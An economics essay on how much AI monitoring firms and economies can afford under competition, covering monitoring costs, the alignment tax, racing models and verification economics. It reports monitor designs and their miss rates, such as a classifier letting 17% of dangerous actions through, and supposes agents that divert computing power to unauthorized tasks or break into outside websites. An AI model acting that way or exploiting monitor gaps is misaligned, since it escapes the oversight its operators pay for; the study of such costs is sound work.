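# How much AI monitoring an economy can pay for under competition

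## What AI monitoring costs consist of and how to measure them

Monitoring an AI system means checking what it does and acting on the results. People, ordinary software or other AI systems can do the checking. The need for monitoring has grown with the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or making purchases. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace this need to a problem economists know from contracts, which cannot cover every case. Developers likewise cannot fully specify what an agent should be rewarded for in training, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimizing.

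Monitoring AI costs money and time, so a firm that skips it can undercut a firm that pays for it, and the same holds between countries. The available figures measure monitoring as a share of computing power, staff, wages, revenue or national income, so without a common measure it is hard to discuss how much monitoring can survive this competition.

### The costs and who pays them

Monitoring has six main costs.

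- Compute for automated monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered design. Cheap detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word) and pass suspicious cases up to costlier AI investigators. OpenAI, which pays for this itself, puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute under watch, inference being the running of a model as opposed to its training. The layering matters a great deal. In the tests in *The Agent Knew* (2026), a language model that reviewed every action used at least 4 times the agent's own compute, and more than 40 times for agents built to run cheaply, while a direct readout of the agent's internal state cost almost nothing.
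- Human review. Usually the firm using the AI pays. Reviewers can only handle so much, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out what should follow when requests outrun them: the firm slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Developers need people too. When OpenAI's system raises its highest-priority alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity.
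- Logging and storage. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes one rule of the EU's AI Act: firms that use high-risk AI systems must monitor them, provide competent human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The developer has a matching bill, since it must build in the automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later.
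- Outside audits. Before Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent Claude Code, it commissioned one outside firm to test the feature against hidden malicious instructions, worked with another on a two-week trial of synthetic attacks, and hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces the user's click of approval before each action with an automated check.
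- Delay. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Delay also arises at the scale of seconds: the monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds per call, longer than any of the agents took over its own turn.
- Useful actions wrongly blocked. The user bears most of this, in lost time.

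The last of these costs, interrupting harmless actions, trades off directly against safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for the check's two stages. The first, a fast filter that errs toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in real internal traffic. The second, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, reduced that figure to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. The compute bill alone would not show either error rate.

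The state pays for the regulators who receive incident reports and for monitoring wherever public agencies use AI. It can also decide by law who else pays, as the EU has done.

Firms can change who pays for monitoring without changing its total cost. When auto mode came out, its check could add slightly to a customer's token use and bill, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on most plans for the check. It still uses the same compute, but Anthropic now bears the expense while competing with other AI developers, rather than customers bearing it while competing with their own rivals.

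### The alignment tax

Most writing on this subject draws on the older, broader idea of an alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra cost of a safe AI system over an equally capable unsafe one. Monitoring is one part of that cost. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also includes developers' time, extra compute and lost performance, as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

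Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax, summarized in the EA Forum's entry on the term. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to bear it or by helping groups of them coordinate so that all do. The other is to reduce it, by favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade developers to pay it.

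Around the start of 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the aligning: researchers, compute, human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time all this takes. (AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* has a parallel scheme of performance, cost and date.)

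Leike also proposed a way to express the performance tax in money. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. Running a model twice on every task and keeping the better answer is a 100% tax. Leike counts running it four times on a tenth of all tasks as a 40% tax, but the extra compute is 30%, because the first run on each task would have happened anyway.

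Leike's post says that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can switch easily. This is the standard objection to expensive safety measures: a lab that accepts a large tax loses out to one that doesn't. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* restates the objection and then disputes it. Leike made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, since they have no customers to lose. If such work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

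Both schemes date from before companies ran agents in large numbers. Leike's examples are InstructGPT and the image generator DALL·E 2. Research papers now often use "safety tax" more narrowly, to mean the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training, which is how *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it.

Monitoring differs from most of what Leike had in mind because most of its cost is ongoing. A developer pays for alignment training largely once per model, however many people use it, but pays for monitoring every time the model acts. *Safety tax functions*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, explains why this matters. People may tolerate a high one-off cost, but an ongoing cost gives competition time to put pressure on those who pay it.

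### The overhead ratio and the cost gap

Two numbers are enough to describe the burden on a firm. The overhead ratio, *m*, is spending on monitoring divided by spending on the AI work under watch. The AI cost share, *a*, is spending on AI as a share of the firm's total costs, with both amounts taken before monitoring. Multiplying them gives the cost gap, the extra unit cost that a monitoring firm bears against a rival that does not monitor:

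cost gap = *a* × *m*

Suppose monitoring adds 10% to what a firm spends on AI (*m* = 10%). The firm's unit cost rises by 0.5% if AI makes up 5% of its costs, and by 6% if AI makes up 60%. The monitoring is equally thorough in both cases, but the smaller increase could be too small to change the firm's rounded prices, while the larger one could lose it customers.

Leike's warning about 10% therefore fits a company whose product is the AI model, where *a* is high. For a supermarket chain or a hospital, the same overhead would be a fraction of a percent of costs, at least while AI remains a small part of what they buy. If AI takes over more of the work, *a* rises and the gap grows with it, even if monitoring gets no more expensive relative to the AI.

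If a firm already monitors, its AI budget probably includes the monitoring, which would overstate *a*. The firm in the second example would show total costs of 106 and an AI budget of 66, or 62%, when the right figure for *a* is 60%. Rivals usually do some monitoring too. If a rival with the same cost share has an overhead of 4%, the cost gap is *a* times the difference in overhead, which is 6 percentage points instead of 10. The formula leaves out any money that monitoring saves, for example by stopping an agent from deleting the firm's own database, and those savings should be counted separately.

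The ratio *m* is also an average over everything the AI does, so overhead can be modest even if the monitor costs several times as much as the agent. If checking a turn costs four times as much as the turn itself, but the monitor checks only one turn in twenty, *m* is 20%. OpenAI's figure is an average of this kind, but it covers only compute. A full *m* would also include the cost of the staff on call and the two-week pause.

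Monitoring can cost a trivial share of GDP even when individual firms have strong reasons to drop it. The national share equals *m* times all AI spending, divided by GDP. With AI spending at 3% of GDP and *m* at 10%, monitoring would take 0.3% of GDP, which a rich country could afford without much trouble. But firms don't decide whether to monitor by looking at GDP. In that same country, the firm with a 60% cost share would still have costs of 106 against a rival's 100.

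### Converting between units

The best evidence on what societies will pay for checking comes from the checking of people, but the units vary. Guard labor, the economists Bowles and Jayadev's term for work that enforces rules and claims instead of producing goods, is measured as a share of the workforce. The cost of complying with regulation may be measured as a share of the wage bill or of revenue. These figures can be compared with each other, or with *m*, only after conversion to a common unit.

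A hypothetical firm shows how much they differ. It spends $15 million a year to employ 200 people. Ten of them are inspectors who check the work of the other 190 and earn $90,000 each, so inspection costs $0.9 million. The firm has total costs of $45 million and revenue of $50 million, and it buys $25 million of goods and services from other firms.

| Measure | Base | Inspection as a share |
|---|---|---|
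| Workforce | 200 people | 5% |
| Wage bill | $15 million | 6% |
| Total costs | $45 million | 2% |
| Revenue | $50 million | 1.8% |
| Value added, the firm's contribution to GDP | $25 million | 3.6% |
| Pay of the people under inspection | $14.1 million | 6.4% |

All the shares in the table describe the same ten people, yet the smallest is less than a third of the largest. Only the last row has the form of an overhead ratio, because it is the only one whose base is the work being inspected. The third row corresponds to the cost gap. Converting a share of the workforce into a share of costs requires knowing how the checkers' pay compares with everyone else's and how much of the firm's costs are wages. Both vary widely between industries, so a single conversion factor for a whole economy is rough at best.

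Developers at large organizations, for example, spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to an earlier study cited in *The End of Code Review* (2026). That is an overhead of 11–18% relative to their other working hours. The ratio of review time to reviewed work is higher, because some of those other hours go to meetings and tasks that nobody reviews.

### Erosion and efficiency gains

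A cut in monitoring made to save money or time is erosion if it raises expected harm and an efficiency gain if it leaves harm unchanged. Both appear as a fall in *m*, so any claim that competition has eroded monitoring needs some evidence about harm as well as spending figures.

Auto mode is a good test of the distinction because it removed a human check and Anthropic measured the effect. Users had been approving 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex. In the study with the 1,053 testers, the researchers swapped one ordinary request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests in a session. Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact numbers may be off, but a gap this wide is unlikely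 to be an artifact. For the typical user, dropping the human check was an efficiency gain that probably also reduced harm.

Anthropic's engineers wrote that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, because the check missed 17% of dangerous actions in their earlier tests. Whether a cut counts as erosion therefore depends on how well people were doing the job before, and a firm's written procedures are a poor guide to that. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so overall harm does not fall in proportion to the rate of harm per action.

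*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that human inspection of code in general is no longer worth its cost, because AI reviewers now find nearly everything a person would. That may be right for many projects, but it depends on how much damage is done by the few defects that only a person would have caught. A more modest way to get the same saving is to reassign reviewers. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats review as a scarce budget that should go where it improves quality most, since time spent rechecking reliable software can't be spent on fragile software. A firm that reallocates well can cut its review hours without becoming less safe.

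*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks their owners never authorized, and owners can pay for verification to discourage it. When all firms verify more, more capacity goes to useful work, firms compete harder for labor, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents partway back toward diversion, so extra spending on verification does not always leave people better off. In the model, it can help if all firms together move a little money from AI capacity into verification. An owner acting alone has too little reason to do this, because each treats the shared risk of a large loss as unaffected by its own choices.

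## The view that competition cuts monitoring to what pays the firm

Even an owner who ignores the shared risk has some reason to monitor, because monitoring prevents some losses that would fall on the firm itself, such as refunds sent to the wrong customers. A firm's private optimum is the amount of monitoring that maximizes its own profit. On the pessimistic view, competition pushes monitoring down to this level even if managers would like to spend more, and nobody pays for the extra monitoring that would protect outsiders unless a rule forces them to.

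On this view, how much a firm monitors its AI agents will depend on how much the firm itself stands to lose from their mistakes, so monitoring will not vanish. Those losses could be large for a bank whose agents move money, and close to zero for a firm whose agents' mistakes harm strangers instead.

### How a cost-saving practice spreads

The economist Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread practices often blamed on greed, such as child labor, bribery and doctored accounts, even among owners who dislike them. He assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, one that owners buy more of as their income rises. When a rival adopts a cheaper, unethical practice and lowers its prices, the market price falls, reducing the owner's income, and the owner buys less ethical conduct. An owner with no profit to spare must copy the rival or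 close.

Bribery illustrates the logic. A bribe that reduces a firm's tax bill cuts its costs, which puts pressure on competitors to pay bribes too. When a firm has to pay a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to, its costs rise and it has a reason to complain to the police. Tax bribes should therefore spread more easily than permit bribes. Permit bribes are still common, which Shleifer attributes to officials who had to buy their jobs and want to recover the money.

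Skipping AI monitoring resembles the tax bribe in that it lowers costs, and the people it might harm seldom know about it. If competition brings the price down to 102, the firm whose costs are 106 with monitoring, against a rival's 100, loses 4 on every sale and has to stop monitoring or leave the market. If loyal customers let it charge 115, it can monitor and still keep 9. The firms that keep monitoring longest should be those with rents, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Shleifer's examples are Nike, with its valuable name, and the richest universities. Rents therefore put a rough ceiling on voluntary monitoring, because a firm can pay for monitoring beyond its private optimum only as long as its rents cover the extra cost.

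He doubts the usual remedies. Customers may eventually reward more ethical firms, but those firms have to survive until then. Moral pressure works mainly on firms that earn rents, and pressure to cut costs often defeats regulation, especially where enforcement is weak. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and wealthier societies pay more for ethical conduct. That helps little with AI monitoring, because such growth takes decades and firms are deciding now how closely to watch their agents.

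Shleifer illustrates his mechanism but does not test it, and later theorists have found conditions under which it fails. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. Profitable suppliers behave as before, though highly ethical ones and non-profits may lower their standards. That exception matters a lot for AI monitoring, because the monitoring at risk is what the more careful firms do beyond the norm.

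*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Niches are plausible for AI, since some firm will probably do well by selling closely monitored agents to hospitals. An emotional response seems less likely, because few people react emotionally to unread logs.

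### The race between AI developers

Shleifer's argument is mostly about cost and price. The developers of the most capable AI also compete on speed, and monitoring takes time as well as money.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows the firm down. The first firm to reach AGI gains an enormous amount, while a catastrophe harms everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race.

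In this model, more firms make the race more dangerous. When a firm spends on safety, it alone slows down, but its rivals share the benefit. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and as more firms share it, they put a larger part of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to go wrong. Past a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

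The effect of extra money on safety depends on the same threshold. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but once the number of firms passes the threshold, they make it riskier. Rich AI developers are therefore not necessarily careful, whereas Shleifer expects rich firms to pay more for ethical conduct.

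Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out a related race with explicit payoffs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and its payoff is

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

Here e^(−*H*) is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, and e^(−*rT*) discounts the payoff at a monthly rate *r* over the *T* months the lab takes to finish. Π is the prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab is worth without the prize.

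Differentiating this gives the loss from delay. A lab that finishes a month later loses a share of its payoff equal to *r* from discounting plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from worse odds of winning. *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs and Gan's other values, the loss is 0.25% plus 2.5%, or 2.75% a month. At that rate, a lab that paused for two weeks, as OpenAI did in 2026, would lose about 1.3% of its expected payoff if no rival matched the pause. A lab could bear that loss once, but the losses would add up if pauses became routine.

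A lab that delays alone also removes only a third of the danger that three labs would remove by delaying together. It will therefore wait a month only if a joint delay would improve everyone's chance of survival by about three times 2.75%, or 8.3%. In general this hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If one rule bound all the labs, an improvement of 0.25% would be enough, because a delay that everyone shares costs nobody the prize.

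Whether more firms make things worse depends on how a model treats newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, while Gan gives each new lab its own. Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four if an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If it does, labs may slow down as more enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

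*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by a co-author of the 2026 model, reaches the opposite result. In it, players choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. For AI, the restrictions limit how much a system may do independently, which is closer to monitoring than a choice of speed is. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, but the loosest player alone sets the risk for everyone, so anyone stricter gives up strength without reducing the risk. All players therefore end up equally lax, at a level that depends only on the player who values winning most.

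Writing *v* for the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*v* / (*N*(*N* + *v*))

Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case when the prize is fairly small, since a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. According to the formula, this holds exactly when *v* is below 1, meaning that the prize for winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. At *v* = 3, the temptation is 0.30 with two rivals and 0.33 with three. An argument for having fewer or more AI developers shouldn't rely on any one of these models.

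The models' results are more consistent on the effect of the prize. In Polborn's model, players drop all restrictions if a lead is decisive enough, even when they value winning very little. In Gan's model, making a lead half as decisive cuts the share of computing power that labs use for capability research from 50% to 8%. Removing the contest altogether lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, not far above the 6% under a binding common rule.

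Those percentages are illustrative: Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at an assumed pace. With a starting risk of 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the difference between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. The contest explains even less of the difference if the labs first take full account of the danger they cause.

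Because the race argument depends on a prize, it applies to only a handful of frontier developers. A hospital or supermarket chain that uses agents to handle invoices does not win its market by automating a month early. Some of these firms will gain a little from moving first, but the cost gap is what matters for nearly all of them.

Even among those developers, competition might raise risk by speeding up capability research rather than by cutting the safety budget. In Gan's model, every lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research. If a rule raises this to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the model then allows, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. A common limit on speed, with the same safety share, would reduce the risk to 4%.

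Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. The model covers safety research but not how well controls or audits work. Still, it points to a weakness in the overhead ratio as a measure, because a developer can keep *m* steady and take more risk by moving faster.

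One careful developer may not slow the others enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to safety, because its rivals respond by slowing down. In Gan's version of the model, when one of three labs slows to the pace of a common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. This limited effect may be why some developers ask for regulation while spending heavily to compete. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common constraints relieve each firm of pressure to sacrifice safety.

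However, two competing firms won't necessarily race, even without a rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of progress in safety. Equally advanced firms both pause while this gap is small and race once it is large. In this model, costly delay is easiest to sustain early.

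### When checking costs more than the work

So far the cost of monitoring itself has stayed put. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will grow relative to the cost of AI work, because computing power makes the work cheaper while checking it takes expert time. In words, their two cost formulas are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)
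- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

Computing power and knowledge both grow, so the cost to automate keeps falling. The cost to verify depends on how long the outcome takes to appear, which ranges from milliseconds for a compile error to years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can foresee an outcome without waiting for it. But if their wages rise faster than their experience saves time, hiring better experts makes verification more expensive.

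A firm gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than a human wage. It checks the result only if checking costs less than *B*, the most it will pay for verification. When automation is cheap and checking costs more than *B*, the firm uses the AI without checking its work.

The pessimistic view is strongest when AI work gets cheaper and checking does not. If a task takes $2 of AI work and $1 of checking, *m* is 50%. If the AI's cost falls to 20 cents and the check still costs $1, *m* rises to 500%. Where the firm has no other costs, a rival that skips the check could charge two-thirds of the careful firm's price before the fall and one-sixth after it, and few firms have rents large enough to absorb that difference.

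Unchecked work can pass automated tests and still contain faults that surface much later, often at someone else's expense. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality and define it as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labor

Alignment runs from 0 to 1. The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check.

The formula overstates the problem. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks, all of equal size, and people can afford to check half of those. The verifiable share is then 30%, and half of the agents' work goes unchecked. The formula gives an unchecked share of 70% because it also counts the 40% of tasks that no firm would give to AI.

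The paper's main indicator, the measurability gap, errs in the other direction by understating how many tasks are automated and unchecked. It is the share of tasks that AI can cheaply do minus the share that people can affordably check, including tasks that AI can't do. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, of which 20 percentage points are tasks AI can't do, the gap is only 10%, although firms leave 30% of tasks automated and unchecked. Both errors are easy to fix by subtracting only the checkable tasks that AI can cheaply do.

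A more serious omission is the firm's own loss when unchecked work fails. Catalini and colleagues mention this loss, but their condition for using AI compares only the cost of running it with a wage. Take a task that a person does for $100 and AI does for $5. A check costs $150, and the AI's failures would on average cost the firm $120 more than a person's, so checking is not worth it. Using the AI unchecked would cost $125 including the extra expected losses, so a sensible firm leaves the job with the person. Under the paper's condition, the firm would automate this task without checking it. Where failures hurt the firm itself, expensive checking may slow automation rather than lead to unchecked automation. The danger is greatest where failures mostly hurt other people, as the private optimum already implies.

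In the paper, buyers can't protect themselves by paying more for checked work, because unchecked output looks like good output until its faults appear. Suppose that buyers value checked work at 120 and unchecked work at 102, while producing it costs 106 and 100. Checking adds 18 of value for 6 of cost, so both sides would gain from it. But buyers who can't tell the difference pay an average price, which is 111 if half of the sellers check. A seller who stops checking saves 6 and still gets almost the same price. As others do the same, the price falls. Once fewer than about 22% of sellers check, the price no longer covers the cost of checked work, and the remaining careful sellers leave the market or stop checking. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden faults. A warranty or a trusted audit could prevent it, so the pessimistic result also requires both to be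 missing or too expensive.

All of this assumes that people have to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues also consider AI checkers, whose cost falls with computing power just as the cost of the work does. They object that the checker would share the blind spots of the AI it checks, and they add a large penalty for this to the rate at which alignment decays. In their equations, however, the penalty multiplies the measurability gap, which cheap AI checks can close. Once the gap is zero, the penalty has no effect, whatever its size. Their warning about false confidence therefore depends on a judgment that AI checks should not count toward closing the gap, which the equations don't establish.

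Experiments can measure how often an AI checker misses an agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so replacing people does not always weaken a check. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and the paper's concern is subtle faults that take months or years to appear. Each task in the paper's model is also either checked or unchecked, which leaves out the cheaper option of checking a sample.

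Catalini and colleagues expect human checkers to become scarcer still, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and firms are giving those parts to AI. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If that continues, the shortage of experienced checkers would arrive years later, when those workers would have become senior. They acknowledge that practice on simulated work could make up for some of the loss, but they don't estimate how much. They also don't estimate the verification budget or the penalty for shared blind spots, so their model gives a reason to expect *m* to rise but doesn't show how high it could go before firms stopped paying.

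## The view that competing firms buy monitoring because it pays

A rival that skips monitoring also gives up whatever monitoring would have saved. If the careful firm has costs of 106 and the careless one has costs of 100, but the careless firm's agents run up another 10 in refunds, wasted computing and botched orders that monitoring would have prevented, then the careless firm's true cost is 110, and it is the one that must raise prices or close. Optimists think this happens often. If so, firms that monitor too little lose out to rivals just as firms that monitor too much do, and competition pushes monitoring toward the private optimum from both sides.

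Pessimists accept that each firm has a level of monitoring that is most profitable for it. The two sides disagree about how high that level is and how much of the harm from bad AI work it would prevent.

### Why employers pay for supervision

Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, set out the logic for human workers, whose effort no contract can fully specify. The employer first announces a wage *w*, an amount of monitoring *m* per hour of labor, and how the chance of dismissal will depend on effort. The worker then decides how hard to work. At the end of the period, the employer pays the worker and either renews the job or hires an identical unemployed worker instead. Here *m* is an amount in the same units as the wage, so the equivalent of the overhead ratio would be *m*/*w*.

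Working harder is unpleasant but makes dismissal less likely, so the worker raises effort until

unpleasantness of a little more effort = fall in the chance of dismissal × (value of the job − value of losing it)

If losing the job would leave a worker $20,000 worse off, and a little more effort cuts the chance of dismissal by one percentage point, that effort is worth $200 to the worker. The employer can strengthen the incentive by paying more, which makes the job more valuable, or by monitoring more, which makes dismissal depend more on effort.

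The employer anticipates this response and looks for the cheapest way to buy effort. As long as the next dollar buys more effort than the average dollar does, spending it lowers the cost of each unit of effort. The employer therefore stops when

extra effort per dollar of wages = extra effort per dollar of monitoring = total effort ÷ (*w* + *m*)

In a made-up example, effort is proportional to (*w* − 12)^0.4 × *m*^0.1, where *w* is the hourly wage, *m* is hourly spending on monitoring, and $12 an hour is the worker's fallback. Each unit of effort costs the employer least when it pays a wage of $21.60 and spends $2.40 on monitoring, which is 11% of the wage. Halving the monitoring at the same wage would save $1.20 an hour, but effort would drop by about 7%, so each unit of effort would cost 1.8% more.

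Doubling the monitoring would also be a mistake, though not a ruinous one. It would raise the cost of an hour by 10% but the cost of a unit of effort by only 2.6%, because the extra monitoring would still get some extra work done. Near any smooth optimum, the extra work similarly offsets much of the added cost, so a firm that wants to monitor somewhat more than is profitable gives up less than the increase in its hourly cost suggests.

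Bowles and Jayadev write that, under quite general conditions, the competitive equilibrium of this economy has positive monitoring, some unemployment, and wages above what workers could get elsewhere. They also think that employers monitor too much. A higher wage only moves money from employer to worker, while an hour of supervision is an hour not spent on production. The employer counts both as costs, and so uses "too much stick, not enough carrot".

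Only part of this applies to AI. An AI agent draws no wage and has no job to lose, so a firm can't substitute pay for supervision, and the argument that employers supervise too much no longer holds. The rule about the last dollar still applies. Suppose 80% of an agent's output is usable without monitoring, and monitoring raises that to 95% while adding 10% to the AI bill. Monitoring then lowers the cost of usable work from 1.25 to 1.16 times the price of raw AI work, so any firm that skips it is at a disadvantage.

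Now suppose that 95% of output is usable without monitoring and 99% with it. Monitoring then raises the cost per usable unit from 1.05 to 1.11, so the firm does better without it. More reliable agents therefore reduce the amount of monitoring that is most profitable for the firm, even if the few remaining errors are the ones that would hurt other people most.

### Truck trip recorders

Cheaper monitoring gives an advantage to the firms that can use it. In the example above, a tool that doubled the checking each dollar buys would raise effort by 7% at the same cost. Something like this happened in American trucking in the late 1980s.

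Before trip recorders, a trucking company knew little about how its drivers drove once they had left the depot. A driver could speed and then take a longer break, while the company paid for the extra fuel and engine wear. Owner-operators, who drove their own trucks, paid those costs themselves, which made them attractive to companies, especially for long hauls. The trip recorder was a black box that logged speed, acceleration, fuel use and when the engine was on. The driver handed in the data after the trip. By 1992 a recorder cost about $500.

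Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, compared census surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%, and from 21.1% to 13.9% on hauls of more than 200 miles. When they grouped the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance, they found that the share driven by company drivers rose most in the groups where on-board computers had spread most. They estimate that the computers explain between a quarter and a half of the fall in owner-driven trucks, though this includes the effect of more expensive systems that also showed dispatchers where a truck was.

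The surveys had no data on speed, so the evidence about driving comes from fuel economy. Long-haul trucks with recorders went farther per gallon than those without, by 0.29 miles when driven by company drivers and 0.13 miles when driven by their owners. Better maintenance could explain a gain for both groups, so Baker and Hubbard attribute the difference of 0.16 miles per gallon to better driving. At $1 a gallon and 100,000 miles a year, that difference is worth about $620 a year, and the recorder pays for itself in roughly ten months.

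The fuel result is only weakly significant, because few owner-operators had recorders. The ownership result is more robust but depends somewhat on method. A simpler linear analysis of all the groups found almost no effect, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to the many groups that already had no owner-operators and so could not lose any. On balance the case supports the optimists. Companies had almost no on-board computers in 1987, but by 1992 they had them in 35% of their trucks on the longest hauls, and they took business from owner-operators as they adopted them. Still, 65% of those trucks had none, so a payback of less than a year does not guarantee quick adoption.

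The company that bought the recorder also paid for the fuel, so it saved money when its drivers slowed down. Slower driving presumably made the roads safer for other motorists too, and they got that benefit for free. Some AI failures, such as an agent corrupting its own firm's customer records, likewise harm both the firm and other people, so the firm has good reason to watch for them. It has less reason to watch for an agent that breaks into a stranger's website to finish a task sooner, since the break-in may save the firm money.

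Instead of monitoring drivers, trucking firms could also let them own the trucks. The nearest equivalent for AI is a vendor that sells finished work and pays for its own failures. The vendor, rather than the customer, would then have the incentive to monitor.

### What protection is worth to a firm

Trip recorders reduced a small, steady waste. The AI failures that worry people most are rare and expensive, more like a security breach. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should pay to make a breach less likely. The firm starts with an expected loss:

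expected loss = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × damage to the firm

Each additional dollar spent on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds by less than the previous dollar did. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that, for two broad classes of curves linking spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and is usually well below that.

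A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Let spending *z* reduce an expected loss *L* to *L*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well security works. The sum of spending and remaining loss is lowest at *z* = ln(*kL*)/*k*. As a share of *L* this is ln(*kL*)/(*kL*), which peaks at 1/*e*. With an expected loss of $1 million, the firm's best choice depends on the price of halving the risk:

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
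|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $279,000 | $144,000 |
| $400,000 | $317,000 | $577,000 |
| $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

So a firm that spends nothing on protection may have found it too expensive. Gordon and Loeb similarly point out that extremely vulnerable information can cost so much to protect that a firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

The 37% is a share of the expected loss, so it has to be converted to a share of AI spending before it can be compared with the overhead ratio. If unmonitored agents would cost a firm 20% of what it spends on AI, monitoring is worth at most 7.4% of its AI spending. OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% of inference compute would pay for itself only if unmonitored agents were expected to cost the company at least 54% of what it spends on that compute. This is conceivable for a leading developer, which could lose its most valuable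 secrets or a large part of its business in one bad incident, but hard to believe for a firm whose agents sort invoices.

According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), later work showed that the ceiling holds for log-convex curves, on which the percentage of remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never rises. Monitoring with a large fixed cost does not meet this condition. If the only system that works costs $900,000 and eliminates an expected loss of $1 million, the firm should buy it, even though that means spending 90% of the expected loss.

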